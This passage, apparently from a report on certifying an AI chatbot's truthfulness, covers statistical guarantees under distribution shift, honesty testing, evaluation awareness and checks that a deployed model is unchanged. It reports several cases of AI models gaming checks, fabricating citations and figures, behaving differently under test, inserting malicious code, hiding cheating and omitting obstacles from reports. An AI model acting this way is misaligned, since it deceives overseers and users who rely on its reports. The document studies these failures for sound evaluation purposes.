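Some of the scoring methods still met the target with the GPT-4 examples, but only by deleting many more true claims. This robustness did not carry over when the researchers changed the model again.

They then made the test harder by replacing some of the true claims with plausible false ones. The filter let many of these through, and the share of answers without false claims fell sharply. When they calibrated the filter on examples with a tenth of the claims replaced and tested it on examples with a quarter replaced, that share was far below the target. Replacing a quarter in both sets brought it back to the target but left many more answers empty. To use this fix, a company would have to know in advance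 how many convincing falsehoods its system will produce.

A bound can fail even when the model and the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models. Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each of the model's numbers, and companies often lower it to save memory. For each multiple-choice question, the system returned a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

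When the settings were the same in calibration and use, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard academic questions. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and it fell to 50.8% with the worst choice of calibration settings for each model.

Lowering a model's temperature after calibration can remove the correct answer from the set. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the calibrated rule keeps every option above 25%. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The order is the same, but the second option now falls below the cutoff and is dropped from the set, even if it is the correct answer.

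The damage varied widely. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the average fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%. On a task of sorting encyclopedia entries into categories, some models barely changed, while one fell to 22% under its worst mismatch. Some mismatches made the sets contain the right option too often. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that a tester could use to predict which changes are harmless.

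The study concludes that changing either temperature or precision is enough to cause failures. The evidence is clearer for temperature than for precision, because the averages reported for each setting include calibrations that differed in both. The study covers only small models choosing from fixed options, so its percentages don't carry over to a chatbot that writes its own answers.

As a simple fix, they also calibrated separately for every combination of settings and used the most conservative threshold. This restored the 90% in nearly all cases, but it made the sets larger and covers only the 12 combinations they calibrated. The railway has an easier option. Its claim specifies the chatbot's version and settings, so the certificate no longer applies if the supplier changes the temperature.

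The wording of passengers' questions is harder to specify in a contract. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 leading models working as agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The comment gives no failure rates. It recommends running each task several times, in several wordings, and reporting how much the results vary. A random sample of real conversations already includes passengers' usual wordings, so the railway would mainly need these extra tests before a change such as the new phone line.

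### Reweighting the calibration examples

If the tester knows how the mix of questions has changed, old examples can stand in for new ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight equal to how much more common its kind of question has become:

w(x) = probability of question x in use / probability of question x in calibration

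When compensation questions go from 5% to 40% of the total, each one gets a weight of 8. The others go from 95% to 60% and get a weight of about 0.63. For a new question x, calibration example i then counts for this share of the total:

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

In the ordinary conformal method for deleting doubtful claims, each calibration answer has a lowest safe cutoff, and the method sets one cutoff high enough for 90% of the answers. The weighted version sets a cutoff high enough for answers that carry 90% of the total weight. That total includes the new question's weight, which the method counts as if no cutoff were high enough, because no expert has checked the answer.

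This can force the chatbot to delete much of its answer. Suppose the calibration set has 99 answers, five of them about compensation. The weights of all 99 add up to about 99, and a new compensation question adds 8, which is about 7.5% of the new total. With a 90% target, that leaves room for only about 2.5% of the weight above the cutoff, which is less than the weight of a single compensation answer. The cutoff must therefore be safe for all five. With a 98% target, the new question alone exceeds the 2% allowance, and the chatbot has to delete its entire answer.

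A common rule of thumb for the loss of information is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The 99 answers in the example are worth only about 28 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the reweighting method on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for prediction ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. After they deliberately changed the mix of test cases, the ordinary method's ranges contained the true value 82.2% of the time, and reweighting raised this to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift themselves.

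To use this formula, a tester must know the weights or estimate them well. The relation between questions and right answers must also stay the same, so reweighting can't help after the refund deadline changes. Every kind of question asked in use must also have had some chance of appearing in calibration. If none of the 99 calibration questions could have been about replacement buses, the formula divides by zero.

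### Estimating the weights from text

Nobody can list the probability of every sentence a passenger might type. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) get around this by turning each question into 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then train a classifier to tell calibration questions from questions in the new domain. If there are equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives a calibration question an 80% chance of coming from the new domain, that question's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

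The new question's weight can be so large that the system has to return every possible answer. Lin and colleagues replace that weight with the largest one in the calibration set, which keeps the results useful, but the guarantee is no longer exact.

One experiment compared a new method with the ordinary one on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, using 16 open models. Both methods were calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. The ordinary method missed its 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models. The new method raised the typical result for every model and helped most where the ordinary method had failed badly. However, it made the sets of possible answers modestly larger, and some pairs still missed the target.

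The method needs only a batch of questions from the new domain, which the railway could collect during the first days of a strike. It needs no checked answers, which is a real saving where checking is expensive. But the remaining shortfall depends on how the scores of right answers differ between the domains, and measuring that difference requires checking some answers from the new domain. The method is therefore useful for adjusting a system but not sufficient for certifying it.

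### Bounds that loosen with distance

A different approach accepts that conditions have changed and works out how much of the guarantee could be lost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For independent questions, the loss is limited by:

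loss ≤ 2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the conditions that produced calibration example i and those of the new question. The tester fixes the weights wᵢ, each between 0 and 1, in advance and usually gives recent examples more weight.

If every example has the same weight and the distance is 0.01, the guarantee could weaken by up to two percentage points. A 90% guarantee would become 88%, which is tolerable, but a 2% limit on errors would become 4%. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that an added loss like this matters most when the original limit is very low, as it is in a truthfulness certificate.

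The mixture calculation gives a tighter bound when a company knows which questions are new. If 5% of questions are completely unlike the calibration set, the distance is 0.05, and the distance formula allows for a drop of almost ten points from a 90% guarantee. The mixture calculation allows for a drop of only 4.5 points. The distance formula is more useful when questions change gradually and nobody can divide them into old and new.

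Suppose the railway gives its latest checked answer a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. After a sudden change of rules, the possible loss in the guarantee is at most 0.99^k, where k is the number of answers that experts have checked since the change, so the guarantee recovers only as fast as experts check answers. The limit on the loss is 37 percentage points after 100 checked answers, 5 after 300 and 1 after about 460.

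Barber and colleagues found that weighting recent data more heavily raised the success rate from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%, on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They needed to know only that recent data were probably more relevant, not how fast conditions were changing. But a certifier who wants to state a guaranteed figure also needs a limit on how far the new conditions differ from the tested ones. Without checked answers from the new conditions, the certifier has to assume that limit.

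### Certifying errors and answers together

The railway promised both a low error rate and answers to at least 85% of questions. After a shift, this combination is harder to certify than a low error rate alone, because the chatbot can't meet the error limit by refusing nearly everything. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, worked out what certifying both requires when the mix of questions has changed but the chance of a wrong answer to each question hasn't.

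Their main negative result is that certification can fail when a tester knows only that no question has become more than, say, twice as common. For any number of test questions, there are cases in which a system would comfortably keep its promises on both error rate and answer rate, but no valid procedure would certify it even half the time. The proof uses a 50% error limit and a 50% minimum answer rate. More data doesn't solve the problem, because the tester also has to know something more about how the mix of questions has changed.

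One such assumption is that the questions fall into groups, fixed in advance, whose shares may change while the mix within each group stays the same. Certification is then possible, using checked answers from the old conditions for the error limit and unchecked questions from the new conditions for the answer rate. Both are needed to estimate the weights that adjust for the change in shares.

A promise closer to what the system can do requires more checked answers. If the chatbot could answer at most 90% of the new questions within its error limit, a promise to answer 85% leaves a margin of five points. A promise of 87.5% halves the margin and requires about four times as many checked answers.

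Liu and colleagues ran simulations in 1,024 settings. Their procedure issued certificates in 583 of them when given the exact weights, but in only eight when the weights were estimated. None of these certificates failed more often than allowed, whereas those from a cruder method that treated its estimates as exact did so in 662 settings. Their procedure issued no certificate when they tested it on a real change, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories. A later analysis suggested that more data wouldn't have helped, because the system couldn't have answered enough of the news questions within the error limit.

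The assumption about groups can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose "late trains" is one group, and more of its questions are now about trains that are 59 minutes late, just under the limit for a refund. The group still makes up the same share of all questions, but its questions have become harder. In a simulation designed to break the assumption this way, the procedure issued false certificates, and its own data did not reveal the problem.

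None of these repairs covers an unforeseen domain. If every tested question was about trains, the results are compatible with any error rate on buses. Reweighting requires calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and the text-based version also requires a batch of new questions for comparison. As the distance between the old and new distributions approaches 1, the loss formula stops guaranteeing anything. Barber and colleagues say that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee its level for a new distribution that bears no resemblance to the old one.

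### Keeping questions inside the tested domain

The railway can limit the claim to questions about refunds on domestic trains, but passengers can still ask the chatbot about buses. The system needs a way to recognise questions outside that scope and refuse them or pass them to staff.

Suppose 5 of every 100 questions are outside the domain, and a separate program catches 90% of them but also wrongly turns away 3% of the questions inside the domain. The chatbot then answers about 92.2 questions inside the domain and 0.5 outside it. If the error rate inside was at most 1% before the program was added, at most 0.95 of the answers inside are wrong. Even if every answer outside is wrong, the total is 1.45 wrong answers out of 92.65, or about 1.6%. The railway meets its 2% limit, and the chatbot could decline about another 7% of questions and still answer 85%.

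The chatbot's own confidence is a poor substitute for such a program. In Shen's tests, every model's typical stated confidence was 80% to 100% on both tasks, including models that did no better than guessing. A more promising starting point is a classifier that compares new questions with the tested ones, like the one Lin and colleagues use to estimate weights.

But the 90% in the example is a test result, which a tester can measure with questions about lost property or seat reservations but not with questions about a ticket that doesn't exist yet. The program might easily recognise questions about lost property but let through every question about the new ticket, because those look like ordinary refund questions. Hostile users can also disguise their questions as ordinary ones, so the certificate should either exclude such users or report a separate test in which people try to make the chatbot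 fail.

Comparing questions also can't detect a change in the facts. "How long do I have to claim?" looks the same before and after the deadline changes. The railway needs a much simpler check for this, one that compares its current conditions, model and settings with the certified versions and sends affected questions to staff if anything differs.

The remaining choice is to test the new domain, which is usually the best option for a refund chatbot. At three minutes an answer, two specialists could each check 300 answers about replacement buses in two working days. If they found no more than one error, the exact bound would be under 2% for those questions, and nobody would need to estimate weights or distances. Reweighting makes more sense in a field like medicine, where checking one answer may take a specialist an hour and the new patients differ from the old ones mainly in known ways,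 such as age.

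## Why true answers on a test do not show that a system is honest

Suppose specialists have now checked the refund chatbot on every topic passengers ask about, including replacement buses, and it has met the 2% limit each time. The railway's managers would also like it to give passengers advice, such as whether an appeal is worth the trouble or whether to take a voucher instead of cash. They reason that a chatbot that tells the truth about refunds will also give honest advice.

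The test results don't show that the chatbot is honest. The specialists could mark only the answers they could check. The chatbot may have behaved differently than it does with passengers because something about the questions suggested a test. And the specialists counted only false statements, but a chatbot can also mislead passengers by choosing which true things to tell them.

### Answers that no evaluator can check

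No specialist can look up whether an appeal will succeed. The railway could wait for the outcome, but one failed appeal doesn't show that "you have a good chance" was false. Long-range forecasts have the same problem, and so does research that would take longer to check than to do.

Some researchers hope that a model rewarded in training for true answers to thousands of checkable questions will also be truthful on questions nobody can check. If the model earns those rewards by learning a general habit of saying what it represents as true, it may keep the habit on the uncheckable questions.

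The same rewards can also teach a model to say whatever the evaluators will accept. This habit produces the same answers as telling the truth wherever the evaluators are right, but training favours it where they are wrong. Suppose staff grade 10,000 training answers and share a mistaken belief that affects 100 of them, such as that nobody can get a refund on a season ticket. A model that always tells the truth earns 9,900 points, and a model that tells staff what they believe earns 10,000. Asked about an appeal, the second model will give whatever advice sounds most convincing to the staff, and a test graded by the same people can't reveal the difference.

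Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give only indirect evidence on whether truthfulness on test questions carries over to other situations, but they count more against it than for it. The MASK benchmark compares what models say under pressure with what they say when asked neutrally. Using it, Ren and colleagues found that training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. If truthfulness on neutral questions carried over easily, accuracy and honesty should have risen together. Truthfulness failed to carry over even from neutral questions to pressured ones about checkable facts. However, the models came from several developers, and other differences in their training could explain part of the pattern.

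OpenAI has also disclosed cases in which a model satisfied a check in a way that defeated the check's purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list large lakes and cite a web page for its answer. It found the right lakes but couldn't provide the citation, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. A tester who checked only the names of the lakes would have passed the agent. When another model failed to find earnings figures for a California county, it invented them and attributed them to a legitimate source.

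Single incidents don't show how often models pursue a score instead of the task, but the security company Gray Swan measures this. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Despite the headline, these rates don't measure lying, but their wide range suggests that the behavior depends heavily on how a developer trains the model. A certifier therefore can't assume that a given model does or doesn't behave this way.

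A more direct experiment would have refund clerks grade the training answers, then have lawyers grade the model on questions that the clerks get wrong or can't judge. If the model's answers matched the lawyers' judgments, that would be evidence that truthfulness carries over to questions the training graders can't reliably judge. It wouldn't show whether the same holds for questions that the lawyers can't judge either.

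### Behaviour during a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In 96% of runs of one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a December 2026 AISI study reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. Even so, a test that usually prompts this thought provides very little evidence about what the model does when the thought doesn't arise. Suppose a tester collects 3,000 error-free answers, enough to support a claim that the error rate is under 1 in 1,000, but the chatbot considered whether it was being tested for 96% of them. The other 120 answers alone give an upper bound of about 2.5%. If passengers' questions rarely prompt the thought, 2.5% is the more relevant bound.

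The tester also can't be sure which 120 answers to use, because a model can identify a question as a possible test without writing that down. Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Models may behave worse when they suspect a test, unlike the cars in the Volkswagen case, which behaved better under test. A study of six models that OpenAI published in November 2026 compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations from real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and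 5–24% of real ones.

The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. The test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, but the study is a good reason not to apply a standard correction for test awareness, since the error can go in either direction.

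OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better on this test also tended to do better in real use. The test can therefore still help a company choose between two models. A certifier has a harder job, because a certificate states an absolute rate, and here the test was off by up to 37 points.

Developers could report how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this point about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But according to cheema, Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made those choices better or worse. Without that information, a better test result is hard to interpret.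 For example, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models did better in one set of AISI tests because of their training or because they recognised the test.

This problem is smaller for the refund chatbot than for an agent that works for hours with many tools. If the tester draws real questions from the logs and sends them through the normal website, the chatbot has almost no way to tell that they are part of a test. Anything the tester has to fake could still reveal the test. OpenAI warns that even real conversations can look artificial when another model simulates the replies from tools, because those replies may be inconsistent. A tester should therefore connect the chatbot to the real booking system, or to an exact copy, rather than use a model to simulate it.

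### Misleading with true statements

The railway saves money when a passenger accepts a voucher that later expires unused. A chatbot that had learned to save the railway money might tell a passenger that the voucher is worth 10% more than the cash refund and arrives immediately. Both statements could be true, and the passenger may still make a bad choice.

*Truthfulness standards and credibility*, the critique of *Truthful AI* mentioned at the start, uses examples like this to argue that evaluators can't measure truthfulness directly. They can only measure whether statements seem true to them, which the paper calls credibility. A developer who has to meet the standard will therefore train for credibility, which rules out blatant falsehoods but still allows every other way of misleading people.

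The post doubts that closing off most of the ways to mislead would help much if a system has a reason to mislead. It compares this to playing chess against a far stronger program that may not give checkmate with its queen. You would still lose, just in a different way. Some of the methods left over are hard for any standard to catch:

- A passenger wrongly believes that vouchers never expire. The chatbot recommends one without mentioning expiry, and the passenger combines the true statement with the false belief.
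- The chatbot says it doesn't know whether an appeal would succeed. Because it has been well informed about everything else, the passenger concludes that the appeal is doubtful.
- Several AI systems each state one harmless part of a misleading story, so no single system is to blame.

The example of the appeal is awkward for the methods described earlier, which treat "I don't know" as harmless.

A certificate could then make things worse by raising trust. People who know that a chatbot sometimes lies will be on their guard. If a certificate assures them that it doesn't, they may relax just as the system switches to less noticeable ways of deceiving them. The post raises this as a possibility to rule out and doesn't show that it is likely, but it does conclude that standards introduced soon would probably do more harm than good.

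One reply is that false statements do harm of their own, so a standard that removes them is worth having even if other harms remain. A passenger who hears the wrong deadline loses money whether or not anyone meant to mislead her. Most errors in the legal and medical tests look accidental in this way, and the chess comparison doesn't apply to a system with no reason to mislead. In a narrow domain, the tester can also list what every answer must mention. Under the railway's rule, an answer that recommends a voucher without giving its expiry date could count as false.

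Supporters also hope to widen the standard with follow-up questions. A tester can ask, "Did you leave out anything that would have changed my decision?" A chatbot that has misled somebody must then admit it or lie, and the standard covers lies. According to the post, this looks promising when specialists do it before release, but less so with ordinary users, who won't ask every time, or with systems that know a user well enough to predict when she won't check.

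Tests on cheating suggest that follow-up questions catch some of it but miss a lot. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five broke the rules at times. When researchers asked about it afterwards, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, but a tester can't rely on the answers whether or not the failure to report is deliberate.

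A true answer to a follow-up question may not predict what the system does either. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often attacked even in cases where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Those answers would have scored well on a truthfulness test.

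Omission is also a problem in current models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, although they performed similarly on most other alignment tests. A count of false statements would not detect this change.

The objection seems right about trust but too pessimistic about narrow standards. Its best suggestion is to show users the worst answers that can still meet the standard. The railway could publish the error rate alongside a few true but misleading answers that its chatbot gave during testing. It should also describe the certificate as a limit on false answers and avoid calling the chatbot "truthful" or "honest".

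### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

A claim about honesty itself needs different evidence, and MASK is the best-known attempt to get it from a model's answers alone. To check that a model holds a belief, the testers ask the neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions to see if the answers are consistent. They count an answer as a lie only if it contradicts that belief, not if the model dodges the question or has no consistent belief.

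Honesty scores have risen a great deal. In early 2025, ten well-known models lied at rates from 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). The top models on Scale Labs' current *MASK* leaderboard score about 96% for honesty, which means they lie in about 4% of cases.

That 96% includes evasions and missing beliefs, which Scale Labs puts at roughly 25–35% of responses across models. If this range holds for the top model, it openly stated its belief in only about 61–71% of cases, and it lied in 5–6% of the cases where it had a belief and gave a clear answer. In the original study, the automated judge's verdicts agreed with human labels 86% of the time, so a measured lie rate of 4% may reflect the judge's mistakes as much as the model's lies.

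The test has other limits for a certifier. It counts only explicit falsehoods, so the voucher advice would pass. People wrote the scenarios to defeat models from 2024, and newer models may recognise them as tests of honesty. A high score would support a broader claim only if someone showed that models with high scores also lie less in real use.

MASK's method has an advantage that the paper doesn't emphasize. The honesty score compares two of the model's own answers, so the tester doesn't need to know the truth. The railway could ask its chatbot, "How likely is this appeal to succeed?" and then ask again after adding an instruction that successful appeals cost the company money. If the estimate drops, something is wrong, even if nobody knows the right estimate. This check would be easy to add to the ordinary test, but it wouldn't catch a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear both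 times.

### Reading internal states

A tester with access to a model's internal activity may find evidence that never appears in its answers. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic did this with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found the answer to a numerical task in a database it wasn't supposed to read. It used the answer but gave a range around it that was "tight but not implausibly tight". The output of a tool that translates internal activity into words described the model as cheating "while maintaining plausible deniability".

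The answer itself was presumably accurate, so it would have passed a truthfulness test. Anthropic says such cover-ups were extremely rare and that the final version behaved better.

A striking example doesn't show how reliable the method is. The certifier would need to know how many lies the readings miss and how often they raise a false alarm. If lies are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms, as with a machine judge of rare errors. To measure the false alarm rate, researchers need many answers that they already know are lies or honest. But whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, which the readings were supposed to reveal. The tool that translates the readings into words can also be wrong.

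For now, readings are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for dishonesty than for certifying that there is none. An outside certifier would also need the developer's cooperation to take them, because users of a commercial chatbot normally see only its text.

### What a supervisor can learn from text alone

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that a supervisor who sees only text cannot verify honesty in general. The paper uses an unusual definition of honesty, under which a system is honest if it gives the right answer when there is one and abstains when there isn't, each with probability at least 1 − ε.

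They prove two results. The first can be illustrated with a question about what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded, where the study exists in one possible world but not in another. A model that responds to the question alone must give each response with the same probability in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to give the study's conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and also abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5, so no such model can be honest in both worlds.

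The proof is correct, but it shows little about real models, which only have to be honest in the actual world and have learned much about it in training. Mason and Anand accept that a system able to look things up could behave differently in the two worlds.

The second result is about whether such a system could learn to do so. The supervisor has a limited budget for checking each answer. If checking an answer would exceed that budget, the supervisor sees only the question and the text, and must give the same reward whether the answer is true or invented. Mason and Anand conclude that training can't teach the system to give the answer when it is true and abstain when it would be invented.

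This proof makes the doubt about uncheckable answers precise, but it depends on its assumptions. The proof covers only what the system learns from the unchecked answer. It doesn't rule out the carry-over that optimists hope for, in which the system learns from thousands of questions that are easier to check to abstain whenever its documents contain no source, and then does the same when nobody can check. Mason and Anand also limit their result to checks made while a system is in use, under time and cost pressure, so it doesn't apply to experts who spend an hour on each answer before release.

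They also prove that adding more judges doesn't help if each judge sees only what the previous one passed on. This result doesn't apply if a judge goes back to the original material or asks further questions.

Mason and Anand's proposed remedy is for companies to release some of the model's internal numbers with its text. They tested per-token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next words. Four small open models answered 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and a supervisor could check 30% of the responses:

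| How the supervisor chose what to check | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8% |
| Length of the response | 87.6% |
| Entropy | 90.2% |
| Entropy, plus looking up citations | 91.8% |

Checking 30% at random would have given at most about 83%, so entropy helps. But counting words, which anyone who can see the text can do, gives most of the same benefit. The models' stated confidence was also informative, because it tended to be higher for invented answers. It ranked a sound answer above an invented one in only 28–36% of pairs, so a supervisor who reversed the ranking would be right in 64–72% of pairs, compared with 76% for entropy. These results don't contradict the theorems, which need only one invented answer that nobody has the resources to check, but they do suggest that text is more useful in practice than the theorems imply.

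Entropy also failed on citations, where it rated real references as more suspicious than invented ones, and it can't distinguish a confident "I don't know" from a confident fact. To support a certificate, it would have to keep working on large current models and on models that developers had trained to keep their entropy looking normal. Mason and Anand leave open whether it would work on models trained this way.

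### Debate between AI systems

Debate is an attempt to check answers that can't be checked directly. One AI system answers a question, a second looks for flaws in the answer, and they argue in front of a human or automated judge. Training rewards whichever system convinces the judge. Suppose the question is whether a delay was the railway's fault. The first system might blame the weather, and the second could point to an entry in the maintenance log from the day before. The judge can't investigate the whole delay but can read that entry. Proponents hope that exposing a false answer is usually easier than defending it, which would make honesty the best strategy.

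*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) works out what this would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

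1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It stays about as honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate an occasional error.

Developers can measure the first claim fairly directly, and they can choose a setting to suit the fourth. The second is the most difficult, because a dishonest debater might break a false conclusion into so many plausible steps that its opponent can't find the bad one, and a judge might prefer the better speaker. The third claim raises the problem of behaviour under test again, which the sketch proposes to address by continuing the training during use.

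The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of safety cases of this kind. AI developers have mostly written them after building a system, to justify releasing it, whereas engineers in industries such as aviation use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

Researchers could test the second claim by holding debates on questions that experts have already settled, in front of judges who don't know the answers. For the claim to hold, the judges would have to choose the true answer much more often than they do without a debate, and keep doing so as the debaters become more capable than the judges. For the railway, new clerks could judge debates about old appeals that a court has decided.

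## Checking the system after it has been certified

Suppose the railway's chatbot is certified in October. In March a passenger asks it about a late train, and the supplier's computers send a reply. Neither she nor the railway can tell whether the reply came from the system that was tested in October.

### Whether it is still the same system

A model's name does not reliably identify the version that was certified, because a developer can change the model without renaming it. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to handle conversations about mental health better, and kept its name. The model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%. This is a small change on a hard test, but the update was not intended to change the model's answers to factual questions. In August 2026 two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at once, the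 new one in ChatGPT and the old one in the programming tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). A certificate that named only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would not have shown which version it covered.

Business customers can usually ask for a version of a model that will not change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that outsiders rarely check whether those customers get one.

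Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to check from the text alone. The auditor collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the system, and as many from a trusted reference, which can be the same system on the day of the test. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same word or word fragment. Then:

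difference = average matches within the reference + average matches within the system − 2 × average matches between the two

If two replies match at 20 of 50 positions on average, whether they come from the same source or different ones, the difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. If replies from the same source still match at 20 positions but replies from different sources match at only 17, the difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To test whether chance could explain the 6, the program shuffles the replies between the two piles many times and recalculates the difference each time.

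In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. The alterations included adding hidden watermarks and storing the model's numbers less precisely, though the test was much worse at detecting the mildest loss of precision. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them differed from the models Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

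A difference is a good reason to retest the system, because the old test results may no longer apply. It doesn't show that the system has become less truthful or that the supplier has committed fraud. Honest suppliers run the same model on different machines and with different settings, and newer methods are designed to ignore such variation. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that first adjusts for differences in sampling temperature. In testing, it met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest services and could detect, for a few cents, a supplier that replaced the model in 10% of requests. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that comparing texts can lead to a false accusation against an honest supplier after someone changes the surrounding instructions, so it compares the system's choice of tools instead.

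This tolerance is partly a drawback for a truthfulness certificate, which covers the temperature and the instructions as well as the model. Changing the temperature alone can invalidate a statistical bound. The railway should therefore prefer the original, stricter test and accept that some alarms will have harmless causes.

Some suppliers also substitute a different model outright. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions at the edge of its knowledge, and found that 7 of 28 resold services didn't match the model they advertised. Most of the mismatches involved expensive Claude models. But subtle cheating may go undetected. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a study that found software-only tests unreliable against it, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions that passing an equality test doesn't certify faithful service, since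 the test covers only the sampled prompts. A supplier that recognised those prompts could send them to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, so real passengers' questions make better test prompts.

Some suppliers also release log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. These can reveal a change as small as one step of extra training, but many suppliers don't provide them.

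### Attestation

Attestation replaces this statistical evidence with a digital signature. A program turns the model's files into a hash, a short string that changes if any number in them changes, and the certificate records it. Some server chips can hash the files they load and sign the result with a secret key built in at the factory. The railway's software then rejects replies from any system whose hash differs from the certified one, and the supplier doesn't have to reveal the model.

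The same chips can attest an evaluation. The tester also hashes the questions, the reference answers and the machine judge. The chip then runs the test and signs a record that ties the score to that exact model, which stops a company from testing one model and attaching the score to another. The record can't show that the reference answers were right. A human expert's verdicts have to be added separately, so someone still has to vouch for them.

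Hardware attestation slows a system down far less than a cryptographic proof like FlashProve's, but the railway has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers with physical access to such chips have also extracted secret keys from some of them.

The hash also detects changes only in the files it was computed from. If the railway hashes the model but not its refund documents, somebody can put the wrong deadline in a document without changing the hash. Hashing everything would catch this, but then even correcting a spelling mistake would break the match.

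### Which changes require a new test

The railway and the certifier should agree in advance on what each kind of change requires, because the company will be tempted to call every change minor. A reasonable set of rules for the refund chatbot would be:

| Change | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| A new or retrained model | Full test with fresh questions |
| New temperature, precision or filter cutoff | Full test, unless the certificate already covers the new setting |
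| New instructions to the chatbot | Comparison with the old version, then a full test if answers change in substance |
| A new refund rule | Staff answer the affected questions until experts have tested them |
| A new phone line or group of passengers | Test on a sample of the new questions |
| Spelling or layout | Entry in a public log |

The comparison in the third row can take little expert time if the tester puts 1,000 recent questions to both versions and experts read only the pairs of answers that differ in substance. If 60 pairs differ, the experts read 120 answers, which takes about six hours at three minutes each. Reading 1,000 answers would take 50 hours. If nine answers have become wrong and four have become right, the measured error rate has risen by half a percentage point.

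Chance could easily produce a split of nine to four, so this comparison can't support a new bound. It works well for catching an update that has broken something, which might produce, say, 40 newly wrong answers and two newly right ones.

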